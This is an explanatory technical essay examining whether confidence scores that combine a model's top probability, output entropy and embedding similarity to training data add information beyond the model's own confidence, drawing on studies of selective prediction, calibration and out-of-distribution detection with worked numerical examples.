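# Whether a confidence score built from model probability, entropy and embedding similarity is an independent measure of uncertainty

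## What the score is made of and how it is judged

A machine-learning model answers nearly every input it receives, including inputs it handles badly. A program outside the model can give each answer a score for how far to trust it. Someone then uses the score to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or discard it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) calls this practice selective prediction, in which the system answers when its confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, often handing the case to a human expert or a stronger model.

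The simplest confidence score is the probability a model gives its chosen answer. A classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the possible answers and picks the one with the largest share. Some systems use a program outside the model to combine that share with the entropy of the model's output and the similarity of the input or answer to known cases. The result is a single number, called a composite score. Whether it is more useful than the model's probability alone depends on what each component measures and what the score is supposed to predict.

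### The three indicators

Base probability is the probability the model assigns to its answer, before any adjustment. In a neural classifier, it is the largest output of the softmax, the function that turns the network's raw class scores (logits) into positive numbers that sum to 1. A system that uses this number alone as its score relies on the model's own confidence.

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the possible answers. For K answers with probabilities p₁ to p_K,

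H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K).

Entropy, H, is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K answers are equally likely. High entropy means low confidence, so a composite score has to reverse the scale. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), a study of numerical predictions by language models, uses 1 − H/H_max, which is 0 when the probability is spread evenly and 1 when one answer has all of it.

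Embedding similarity measures how close a new item's vector is to the vectors of reference items, usually the nearest training examples, and does not use the output distribution. An encoder produces these vectors, called embeddings, so that similar items land close together. The common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An alternative is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average of a class in units of the class's spread in each direction. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) lists both Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance as established ways to detect unfamiliar inputs.

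Here are two inputs to an imaginary classifier with four classes, where ln 4 is 1.39:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Base probability | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Entropy in nats | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Normalised-entropy confidence, 1 − H/ln 4 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Similarity to nearest training examples | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Plain average of the three | 0.56 | 0.56 |

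A score of 0.56 can't be read as a 56 per cent chance that the answer is right, because nobody has yet compared the score with outcomes. The equal weights and the scale of each part are choices. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, rescale cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result. This changes A's similarity from 0.62 to 0.81 and raises its average to 0.63, even though the input is the same.

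The table also shows what averaging can hide. On A the model hesitates over a fairly familiar input, whereas on B it is nearly sure about an input that resembles almost nothing in the training data. A reviewer would probably want to treat the two cases differently, and the average gives no means of telling them apart. (Less crude rules for combining the indicators exist.)

Entropy and base probability are computed from the same four class probabilities. If the top probability is 0.70, the normalised-entropy confidence can only range from 0.32, when the other three classes share the rest equally, to 0.56, when one of them has all of it. Entropy therefore adds some detail about how the remaining 0.30 is divided, but no information from outside the model's output.

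### Three senses of "outside"

The word "outside" covers three arrangements, and they differ a good deal in how much new information they could supply.

In the weakest form of independence, separate code computes the score from the model's outputs. Another team may own the code, or it may run on another machine, but all its inputs still come from the model's probabilities. If the model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, the high base probability and the low entropy both make the confidence score too high.

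Other programs use the model's internal features. A neural classifier first converts an image into a vector in its next-to-last layer, and a final step turns that vector into class scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, store these vectors for the training images that the classifier got right, remove the main directions of variation, and measure the distance from a new image to its hundredth-nearest neighbour within the predicted class. In one of their models the layer holds 768 numbers, while the top probability is a single number, so the features may well contain information that the probability lacks. But the same training produced both, so a network that has learned to represent a wolf as a husky can place the wolf's vector close to those of huskies, and the distance would then not flag the error.

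Embedding similarity is most separate from the model being judged when the embeddings come from an encoder trained apart from that model. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) took six image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used other networks to decide when to trust them, chiefly versions of DINO, which learns from images without labels. They embedded all the training photographs and accepted a classifier's answer for a new image if at least N training images lay within a cosine distance L of it. They tuned N and L on three quarters of a second photograph collection, ImageNet-V2, and kept them fixed for the tests. Once N and L are set, the decision uses neither the classifier's probabilities nor the label it chose.

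How separate the encoder is from the classifiers depends on which encoder is used. MobileNet-V2 and the first version of DINO learned from ImageNet-1K, the same images the classifiers trained on, while the second version of DINO learned from a different set of 142 million images. The choice of encoder also affects the results, so a similarity of 0.62 means little without knowing which encoder produced it. Kazanskii and Kasianov measured how much accuracy rose as the filter became stricter, as a share of a theoretical maximum. For one classifier, on the held-out quarter of ImageNet-V2, a DINO-v2 encoder reached about 45 per cent of that maximum and MobileNet-V2 about 19 per cent. These encoders differ in both size and training data, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

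### The same indicators for language models

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, or pieces of words, each with its own probability, and there are several ways to combine these into one base probability. Bouchard and Chauhan use the geometric mean or the lowest value, while *From Critic to Confidence* uses the plain mean. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.62, the lowest value is 0.30 and the plain mean is 0.70. For entropy, *From Critic to Confidence* computes the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at each step and averages it over the answer.

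Similarity can refer to two different signals. One is similarity to known data, which a program measures, as with images, by comparing the question or the answer with training examples or with cases that people have already checked. The other is similarity among several answers to the same question. The program asks the model the question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and checks whether the answers agree. Bouchard and Chauhan draw 15 further answers, embed them and the original with a sentence encoder, and average the cosine similarity between the original and each of the others.

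They also compute a variant called semantic entropy. A second language model groups the 16 answers by meaning, and they calculate the entropy over the groups. If 12 answers share one meaning and the other 4 share another, the entropy is 0.56 nats out of a maximum of ln 16, or 2.77, which gives a normalised confidence of 0.80.

Agreement among samples may be measured with a separate encoder, but the samples still come from the model being judged. This measure is closer to entropy than to a comparison with outside data, because it estimates how tightly the model's answers cluster. A model that repeats one false answer sixteen times gets a perfect agreement score. Similarity to known data does not reward repetition in this way, but a false sentence that differs from a true one by a single digit may lie very close to it in the embedding space.

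Users can also ask a language model to give its confidence as a number in its written output. This stated confidence is an additional signal, not one of the three indicators.

### Wrong answers and novel inputs

People use confidence scores to predict whether an answer is wrong and whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from outside the training distribution. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats these as two related problems and tests one score on both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two successive checks, each with its own score and threshold. The system first checks whether the input is OOD, and if it isn't, checks whether to trust the label.

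Being misclassified and being unlike the training data often occur together, but neither implies the other. A classifier can mislabel an ordinary photograph, and it can correctly label a strange one if a correct label exists. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested unfamiliar inputs both with and without a correct answer. They showed handwritten characters from other alphabets to a network that recognises digits, so any answer it gave would be wrong. They also took a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* text to label parts of speech and ran it on tweets, which still contain nouns and verbs that it may label correctly.

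Novelty also comes in degrees. A near-novel input, such as a new species shown to a bird classifier, closely resembles the training data, while a far-novel input, such as a scanned invoice shown to the same classifier, hardly resembles it at all. The main hope for composite scores is that they will flag confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave high probability. Almost by definition, the model's own confidence doesn't flag these errors.

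### How to measure a score

The most widely used measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. When the task is to detect novel inputs, the pair is one familiar and one novel input. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size.

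Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability, which is a classifier's base probability, as their score. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on small photographs in ten classes and 0.87 on small photographs in a hundred classes. The networks gave their wrong answers an average probability of 86, 80 and 66 per cent on the same three tasks. Those probabilities are badly misleading if taken at face value, but the ranking worked because right answers tended to score even higher.

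In a more extreme case, the digit classifier assigned random noise a mean probability of 91 per cent, but the AUROC for separating noise from digits was still 0.90. Novel inputs that resembled the training data were much harder to separate. For the part-of-speech program, AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper text.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score based on how far the output distribution is from uniform. This divergence equals ln K − H, where K is the number of classes and H is the entropy, so for a fixed K it ranks cases exactly as normalised entropy does. The score's results correlated highly with those of the maximum softmax probability.

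A decade later, their baseline is still the standard comparison. Shin and Kim call it canonical for predicting failures, and *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration methods, describes it as a continuing reference point. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence for a composite score. The score has to beat base probability on the same model and inputs.

There is a theoretical reason why that is hard for wrong answers. Rabanser describes Chow's 1957 rule: if the true probability of each answer is known, the best policy is to give the most likely answer whenever its probability reaches a threshold set by the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is at least 0.8. If the model's probabilities were the true ones, no second indicator could improve on this policy. The case for a composite score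 therefore depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and on whether the added indicators capture any of that difference.

The risk-coverage curve relates more directly than AUROC to the decision a user faces. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. As the threshold tightens, coverage falls and, with a good score, so does risk. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong. If the score ranks both errors lowest, risk is zero up to 80 per cent coverage. If it ranks one error lowest and the other highest, risk at 80 per cent coverage is one in eight, and tightening the threshold further raises it.

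The area under this curve summarises a score in one number, and lower is better. However, a more accurate model gets a smaller area even if its score ranks cases poorly, so Shin and Kim subtract the smallest area possible at the model's error rate. Li and colleagues extend the curve to mixed data by counting every accepted novel input as a failure. If a system accepts 90 familiar inputs and gets 9 wrong, its risk is 10 per cent; if it also accepts 10 novel inputs, its risk rises to 19 per cent. This rule is reasonable for a digit classifier given a letter, but the part-of-speech program may have labelled the tweet correctly, and the rule would still count that as a failure.

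Calibration is a separate property. It is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right at each score level. About 80 per cent of answers with a score near 0.8 should be right, for example. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It is computed by sorting the answers into bins by score, taking the absolute difference between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with a mean score of 0.90, of which 80 per cent are right, and another holds 40 answers with a mean score of 0.60, of which 65 per cent are right. The error is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

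Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every score leaves AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged, but a score that was well calibrated no longer is. Conversely, a score that gives every answer the model's average accuracy has an expected calibration error of zero but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### A composite in use

Applied studies use several kinds of composite score. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) rates each emissions prediction from 0 to 100, using a small model trained on labelled errors, with Mahalanobis distance and several uncertainty estimates as inputs. A cancer study by Mikkonen, Rintala and Fortino (2026), *Hierarchical modeling of tumor subtypes in cell lines using large-scale genomic datasets*, uses a simpler rule whose parts are easy to inspect.

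The researchers trained a classifier on the gene activity of 5,612 tumours and 8,939 non-cancerous tissue samples, then used it to assign 802 profiles of laboratory-grown cancer cell lines to tumour subtypes. Cell lines diverge from the tumours they came from and some are mislabelled, so anyone picking a line for a drug experiment needs to know which assignments to rely on.

For each profile, the researchers computed the entropy of the predicted probabilities, the gap between the two highest probabilities (closely related to base probability), and a distance from the training data. They based the distance on correlations between gene profiles in place of an embedding. They flagged the worst tenth of the profiles on each measure. No flag meant high confidence, one flag medium, and two or three flags low. This gave 612 high-confidence predictions, 141 medium and 49 low. The researchers recommend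 using the high-confidence predictions directly and treating the low-confidence ones as ambiguous.

Entropy and the gap were nearly the same signal, with a correlation of 0.96, and neither tracked the distance. The rule therefore counts the model's uncertainty about an assignment twice and the profile's unfamiliarity once. An uncertain assignment of a familiar profile can easily get two flags and fall in the low tier, while a confident assignment of a profile unlike anything in the training data gets one flag and stays at medium, even though that is where one would look for confident errors.

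The tiers are also relative, because each measure flags its worst tenth, about 80 profiles, however good or bad the predictions are. "High confidence" therefore means only that a profile was outside the worst tenth on all three measures. Mikkonen and colleagues do not report an error rate for each tier, and one would be hard to obtain because the labels of the cell lines are in doubt.

They did have a small external check, a breast-cancer dataset with known subtypes. There, distance from the training data had almost no correlation with errors (0.01) for hierarchical classifiers, the type they used on the 802 profiles. The correlation was 0.48 for flat support vector machines, which choose among all the subtypes in one step, so distance was of some use as a warning of errors for those models.

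## The view that an outside score adds information

By Chow's rule, a second indicator can help only where the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Supporters of outside scores argue that this happens far from the training data, because a classifier's probability for an input doesn't take into account whether the training data contained anything similar. The classifier learns a boundary between classes, and the probability depends on which side of the boundary the input lies and how far from it.

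### Why confidence grows away from the data

Distance from the training data can show that an input is unfamiliar when probability and entropy do not. For example, a classifier might have one feature, x, and two classes, A and B, with training examples of A between −2 and −0.5 and of B between 0.5 and 2. If the logit for B is 2x, the probability of B is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This probability is 0.88 at x = 1, among the B examples. At x = 10, which is 8 units from the nearest training example, it is 0.999999998, and it keeps approaching 1 as x increases. Entropy falls from 0.37 nats at x = 1 to almost zero at x = 10, so a score based only on probability and entropy gives x = 10 a higher confidence than x = 1.

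Much larger networks behave in the same way, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each logit then equals α times a fixed slope plus a constant, so the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows with α. Because softmax depends only on these gaps, the leading class's probability tends to 1. This holds for almost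 every starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in the same region.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not remove the problem. It divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 10, the one-feature classifier's probability at x = 10 falls from 0.999999998 to 0.88, but its probability at x = 100 is 0.999999998. The probability for the familiar input at x = 1 also falls, to 0.55.

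Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on image classifiers by scaling up random noise images until the top probability reached 99.9 per cent. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. But when the researchers cut the scaled noise back to that range, ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7 per cent of the noise images a confidence above 95 per cent. The effect was milder with real photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 95 per cent confidence on CIFAR-10 test images and 80 per cent on house numbers, so a lower base probability was still some indication of unfamiliar input.

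A second theorem from the same paper covers radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with the input's distance from a stored training example. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

Hein and colleagues retrained the classifier instead of proposing an outside score. They added a penalty for confident outputs on noise and on its worst-case variations. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98, but the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100, a more closely related set of photographs, stayed at about 0.85. For someone who can't retrain the model, the obvious alternative is a distance computed afterwards.

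### Distances in the classifier's own features

An early version came from Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. They find the k training examples nearest to the input in the network's next-to-last layer and weight each one by e^(−d), where d is its Euclidean distance from the input. The score is

D(x) = (total weight of the neighbours with the predicted label) / (total weight of all k neighbours).

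Suppose the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 1 and 2, and only the first two have the predicted label. Then D = (0.368 + 0.368)/(0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135), or 0.84.

Despite its name, the score depends more on whether the labels agree than on how far away the neighbours are. Adding 10 to every distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so D does not change. In the one-feature example, if the k neighbours all belong to class B, D is 1 at x = 1, x = 10 and x = 100. D can flag a prediction that conflicts with the nearby labels, but it does not reliably add the information about distance that softmax lacks.

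The results depended on how Mandelbaum and Weinshall trained the network. With ordinary training, D predicted errors no better than entropy. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.79, against 0.83 for entropy, and the two scores were close on STL-10 (another set of photographs) and equal on images of house numbers. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that pulled images of the same class together and pushed different classes apart. With this change, D beat entropy on all three datasets, with 0.853 against 0.837 on CIFAR-100 and 0.824 against 0.786 on STL-10. With adversarial training, in which the network also learns from slightly altered images designed to mislead it, D beat entropy on two of the three. Neighbours therefore added information mainly when training had arranged the feature space for that purpose, which users of a finished model can't count on.

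Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed a score for classifiers that are already trained. They note that calibration typically leaves the order of the model's confidence scores unchanged, so it can't help when the order itself is wrong. Their method can first discard the training examples in the sparsest parts of each class, since these may be outliers. The trust score is then

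(distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

A value below 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the one the classifier chose. In the one-feature example, the trust score is very large among the B examples. At x = 10 it is 10.5/8, or 1.31, and at x = 100 it is 100.5/98, or 1.03. As the input moves away from the B examples, the trust score falls towards 1, which would mean the input is equally far from both classes, while base probability approaches certainty.

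On five standard datasets with few features, the trust score identified right and wrong answers better than the model's own confidence for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Its advantage shrank as the researchers trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets, where the researchers measured distances in the network's later layers, it gave little or no improvement, and they call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Together, the two studies give fairly weak support for using distances in an ordinary image classifier's features to measure uncertainty.

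Both scores leave out the classifier's probabilities. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes NeighborAgg, which combines the classifier's output with the labels and similarities of nearby examples. On credit-default data, NeighborAgg generally lowered the confidence of misclassified cases, most sharply where the surrounding data were dense and the neighbours therefore provided the most evidence against a wrong answer.

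### Distances from a separate encoder

If the classifier's own features are the weak point, a filter can measure distance in another network's features instead, as Kazanskii and Kasianov's does. They tested it on the held-out part of ImageNet-V2 and on about 10,000 images from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. ObjectNet is much harder. DeiT-Base, the most accurate of their six classifiers on ImageNet-V2, was right on 70 per cent of the held-out ImageNet-V2 images but only 27 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

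With the best encoder, a DINO-v2 model, DeiT-Base achieved 45 per cent of the maximum gain in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but only 21 per cent on ObjectNet. The accuracy of accepted answers, averaged over coverage from 10 to 100 per cent, rose from 70 to about 83 per cent on ImageNet-V2 and from 27 to about 43 per cent on ObjectNet. Most of the answers the filter accepted on ObjectNet were therefore still wrong. The ObjectNet figure is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across three groups of classes.

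The encoder's training data may explain part of the gain. Kazanskii and Kasianov compared DINO-v1 and DINO-v2 encoders that produce vectors of the same length. On ImageNet-V2, DINO-v2 did better for all six classifiers, by 2 to 7 percentage points of the maximum gain. They credit its larger and more varied image collection, although the two versions also differ in training method.

Adding another measure of similarity does not necessarily add information. Kazanskii and Kasianov combined encoders by letting the best one accept some of the answers and passing the rest to the others. For DeiT-Base, the combination reached 36 per cent of the maximum on ImageNet-V2 and 14 per cent on ObjectNet, both below the best encoder alone. They suggest that their combining rule was too simple, or that the encoders had learned from data that were too similar.

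These gains are relative to accepting every answer. Kazanskii and Kasianov do not compare them with the gains from a filter that uses base probability, so the study shows that outside distance is related to errors, but not that it adds information to the model's own confidence. They compared distance with classifier outputs only for detecting novelty, where a ResNet-101 classifier's base probability separated ObjectNet from familiar images slightly better than encoder distance did (AUROC 0.89 against 0.85).

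### Similarity, distance and magnitude in one formula

Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, goes further and puts the neighbours inside the probability calculation. The method replaces the softmax at the end of a language model used as a classifier. The language model's weights stay fixed, and a small trained network, called an adaptor, turns its internal features into a shorter vector and a new set of logits. The calculation then has three ingredients:

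- Similarity, q, is a count. Starting with the nearest training example, the program counts neighbours as long as each one has the same predicted label as the new input and that prediction was right. It stops at the first neighbour that fails.
- Distance, d, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of held-out examples that lie farther from the training data than the new input does, calculated for each true class, with the smallest result used. If the input is farther away than every held-out example, d is 0.
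- Magnitude is the ordinary logit, z, for each class.

The probability of class i is (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the classes. Softmax is the special case where 2 + q = e and d = 1.

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. The new formula gives 0.998 if q is 50 and d is 0.8. If the nearest neighbour fails the check, q is 0 and the probability falls to 0.75, with d still at 0.8. If q is 50 but d is only 0.1, the probability is 0.69. When d is 0, both classes get 0.50 however large the logits are. This is the behaviour Hein and colleagues wanted far from the data, provided that the adaptor's vectors for such inputs are also far from those for the data.

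The program then accepts an answer only if p, the new probability of the predicted class, reaches a threshold for that class and the smaller of q and (2 + q)^p reaches a minimum. It sets both the threshold and the minimum from held-out data, aiming for 95 per cent accuracy in every class. For one sentiment classifier the minimum was 52.2, so the program rejected any review with 52 or fewer qualifying neighbours, even if p was close to 1.

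Schmaltz trained classifiers on movie reviews and tested them on other reviews and on 4,750 social-media posts. Schmaltz also trained another pair of classifiers to judge simple factual statements written from templates, and tested them on 245 statements generated by a language model. The table compares the full SDM rule with two plain thresholds of 0.95, one on the language model's probabilities and one on the softmax of a similar adaptor. Each cell gives the accuracy of the accepted answers, then the share accepted.

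| Model and test set | Language model's own softmax | Adaptor with softmax | SDM rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, movie reviews | 93%, 98% | 99%, 84% | 99%, 68% |
| Phi-3.5, social-media posts | 78%, 96% | 85%, 9% | 100%, 1% |
| Phi-3.5, factual statements | 84%, 97% | 87%, 41% | 100%, 12% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, movie reviews | 93%, 100% | 99%, 87% | 99%, 74% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, social-media posts | 68%, 99% | 87%, 10% | 95%, 2% |
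| Mixtral 8x7B, factual statements | 73%, 100% | 89%, 42% | none accepted |

On unfamiliar text, the SDM rule was the only one of the three to keep accuracy at or above 95 per cent whenever it accepted anything. But the adaptor with ordinary softmax had already cut acceptance of social-media posts to about a tenth, so a large part of the drop in acceptance came without similarity or distance. Adding those two led to the rejection of most of the answers the adaptor still accepted, which were right only 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

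The SDM rule accepted only one in a hundred of the social-media posts, although Phi-3.5's own answers were right for about three-quarters of them. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence because so few answers were accepted. With Phi-3.5, the rule accepted 12 per cent of the factual statements, or about 29, and 29 right answers out of 29 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 10 per cent. Every one of those answers was "true", so the rule never accepted a judgement that a statement was false.

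Similarity contributed information of its own. On the familiar movie reviews with Phi-3.5, a version that used only distance and the logits accepted 54 per cent of answers at the 0.95 threshold. Including similarity raised this to 81 per cent at the same threshold, and accuracy was 99 per cent in both cases. The count of well-predicted neighbours therefore let the system keep more good answers, as well as reject bad ones.

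### Blind spots and misleading neighbours

The main objection is that a distance computed from an encoder's embeddings depends on another trained network, which has its own blind spots and may give a novel input almost the same vector as a familiar one. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it treats a vector and ten times that vector as identical. A poor choice of encoder can remove most of the benefit. The gain that Kazanskii and Kasianov found for DeiT-Base on ObjectNet fell from 21 to 4 per cent of the maximum when MobileNet-V2 replaced DINO-v2.

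Even with a perfect encoder, embedding similarity would measure only resemblance to the training data, and an input can closely resemble that data and still get the wrong label. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the classes are reasonably well separated and there is enough data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. Where classes overlap, the best possible classifier also makes mistakes, so the trust score can flag an unreasonable answer but isn't guaranteed to flag a wrong one.

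Proponents reply that a good score uses more than resemblance. D and the trust score compare the predicted label with the labels of nearby examples. Schmaltz's count also requires the model to have classified those neighbours correctly, so an input in a region where the model often fails gets a low count even if the region is full of training data. This answers part of the objection. If a classifier mislabelled several wolves as huskies in training, a new wolf near them will get a low count. But if the new wolf is near real huskies that the classifier labelled correctly, the count will be high and the score will miss the error.

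Supporters of this view can also say that an outside indicator need not be reliable alone, as long as it misses different errors than the model's probability does. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which base probability misses 20 and distance misses 50. If the misses are unrelated, both measures miss only about 10 of the same errors. If all 20 are among the 50, distance catches none of the errors that probability misses.

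Mandelbaum and Weinshall's experiments with pairs of networks offer a small test of whether using a separate network improves a confidence score. When both networks had the special training, scoring one network's answers with its partner's features instead of its own changed the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.872 on CIFAR-100, from 0.834 to 0.832 on STL-10 and from 0.924 to 0.929 on house numbers. Scoring an ordinary network's answers with a specially trained partner's features raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 much more, from 0.775 to 0.876. Most of that improvement probably came from better features rather than from using another network.

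## The view that the score repeats the model's own confidence

Those who doubt that composite scores add anything mainly argue that calculating a score outside a model does not make its inputs independent of the model. If base probability and entropy both indicate high confidence, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because both come from the same output.

How far the argument holds depends on the indicator. For entropy, most of the answer can be derived algebraically. For embedding similarity, the answer depends on where the vectors come from and on what "independent" means.

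### What entropy can add to base probability

With two classes, entropy adds nothing to the ranking. If the top class has probability p, the other has 1 − p, and the entropy is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

known as the binary entropy. Its slope is ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever p is above one half, and the larger of two probabilities is never below one half. Entropy therefore falls steadily as p rises, from 0.67 nats at p = 0.6 to 0.50 at 0.8 and 0.33 at 0.9. Ranking answers from lowest to highest entropy gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest base probability, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve are also the same.

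With more than two classes, entropy splits into two parts:

H = h(p) + (1 − p) × R.

The term h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the top class is the right one. R is the uncertainty about which other class is right if the top one is wrong, or more exactly the entropy of the other probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. (*Quantum information theory* uses a similar split to prove Fano's inequality, a standard bound relating entropy to the chance of error.) R is 0 when a single rival has all the remaining probability and ln(K − 1) when the other K − 1 classes share it equally. For p of at least one half, this gives

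h(p) ≤ H ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) ln(K − 1).

The lower limit depends on the condition on p because, if p were below one half, a single other class with all the remaining probability would be the top class.

For a base probability of 0.9, the possible range of entropy grows with the number of classes:

| Number of classes | Lowest entropy (nats) | Highest entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
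| 4 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

With 1,000 classes, base probability and entropy can rank inputs in opposite orders. An input with probability 0.9 on one class and the rest spread evenly over the others has an entropy of 1.02 nats, while an input split equally between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Confidence in the first input is therefore much higher when measured by base probability (0.9 against 0.5), but lower when measured by entropy.

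Studies differ on whether this extra detail helps. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which tested models that label every pixel of an image, found no significant difference between top probability and entropy in catching errors or detecting novel inputs. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) also found no meaningful difference for fine-tuned classifiers. But *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), which gave language models varying amounts of context for each question, found an advantage for entropy. Where the gap was widest, entropy accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in accuracy, compared with 19 per cent for confidence.

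### Entropy on reviews by unfamiliar people

Yona, Feder and Laish (2022), in *Useful Confidence Measures*, argue for using more of the model's output than the top probability. They compare two predictions over ten classes, both with 0.9 on the top class. The first gives the remaining 0.1 to a single rival, and the second spreads it over the other nine classes. They suggest that the first deserves more confidence, because the model is choosing between two definite options. The first also has lower entropy (0.33 nats against 0.54), which indicates more confidence. But its margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, is smaller (0.80 against 0.89), which indicates less. The rest of the distribution contains extra detail, but it isn't obvious in advance whether that detail should raise or lower confidence.

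Yona and colleagues tested these measures on models that predict an Amazon review's star rating, from one to five, from its text. All were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model. One was trained in the standard way, and the others were trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) or group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), two methods meant to handle changes in the data. The test reviews came from people who had written none of the training reviews.

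The table gives calibration error before and after temperature scaling, with equal numbers of answers in each bin. The researchers used other reviews by familiar people to choose a separate temperature for each measure.

| Training | Base probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.7, then 2.0 | 10.7, then 10.4 | 2.7, then 1.4 |
| IRM | 17.1, then 2.7 | 12.8, then 7.2 | 8.3, then 2.1 |
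| GroupDRO | 5.7, then 1.9 | 15.9, then 13.8 | 4.9, then 2.6 |

Before scaling, entropy had the lowest error for all three models. Much of this advantage may come from its scale. With five classes, normalised-entropy confidence is lower than base probability whenever the base probability is 0.6 or more. Entropy confidence will therefore often be closer to an overconfident model's true accuracy, even if it contains no new information. Scaling removed most of the gap for the standard model and reversed it for GroupDRO.

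The researchers' more relevant measure here is sharpness, which is how much the actual error rate varies between confidence levels. When each level contains the same number of answers, sharpness depends only on how a score ranks them. After scaling, entropy was at least as sharp as base probability for all three models, which is some evidence that the smaller probabilities held information about errors that the top one lacked. This evidence only partly addresses the sceptics' view, since the information still came from the model's own output. Yona and colleagues did not test whether entropy detects novel inputs.

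### Similarity in the model's own features

Embedding similarity overlaps with the model's confidence less than entropy does, but it can share the model's errors when the embeddings come from the model's own features. In a neural classifier, the logit for each class is a weighted sum of the values in the next-to-last layer. Two inputs with the same vector in that layer therefore get the same base probability and the same distance to every training example. If the network maps a photo of a wolf to the same vector as a photo of a husky, no score computed from that vector can reveal the mistake.

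Less extreme mistakes can have a similar effect. Apart from a constant, the logit for a class is the product of the length of the input's vector, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that the weight vectors in trained networks have similar lengths and that the training examples of each class mostly lie in the direction of that class's weights. So if the network confidently calls a wolf a husky, the wolf's vector will tend to point towards those of the huskies, and its cosine similarity to them will probably be high too.

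Even so, distance can contain information that the probabilities lack. With ten classes, the probabilities depend on only nine differences between logits, and so on at most nine directions in the feature space. If the layer holds 768 numbers, an input can move away from the training data in the other 759 directions without changing its probabilities. Distance can reflect that movement, but this is useful only if novel or misclassified inputs tend to move in those directions.

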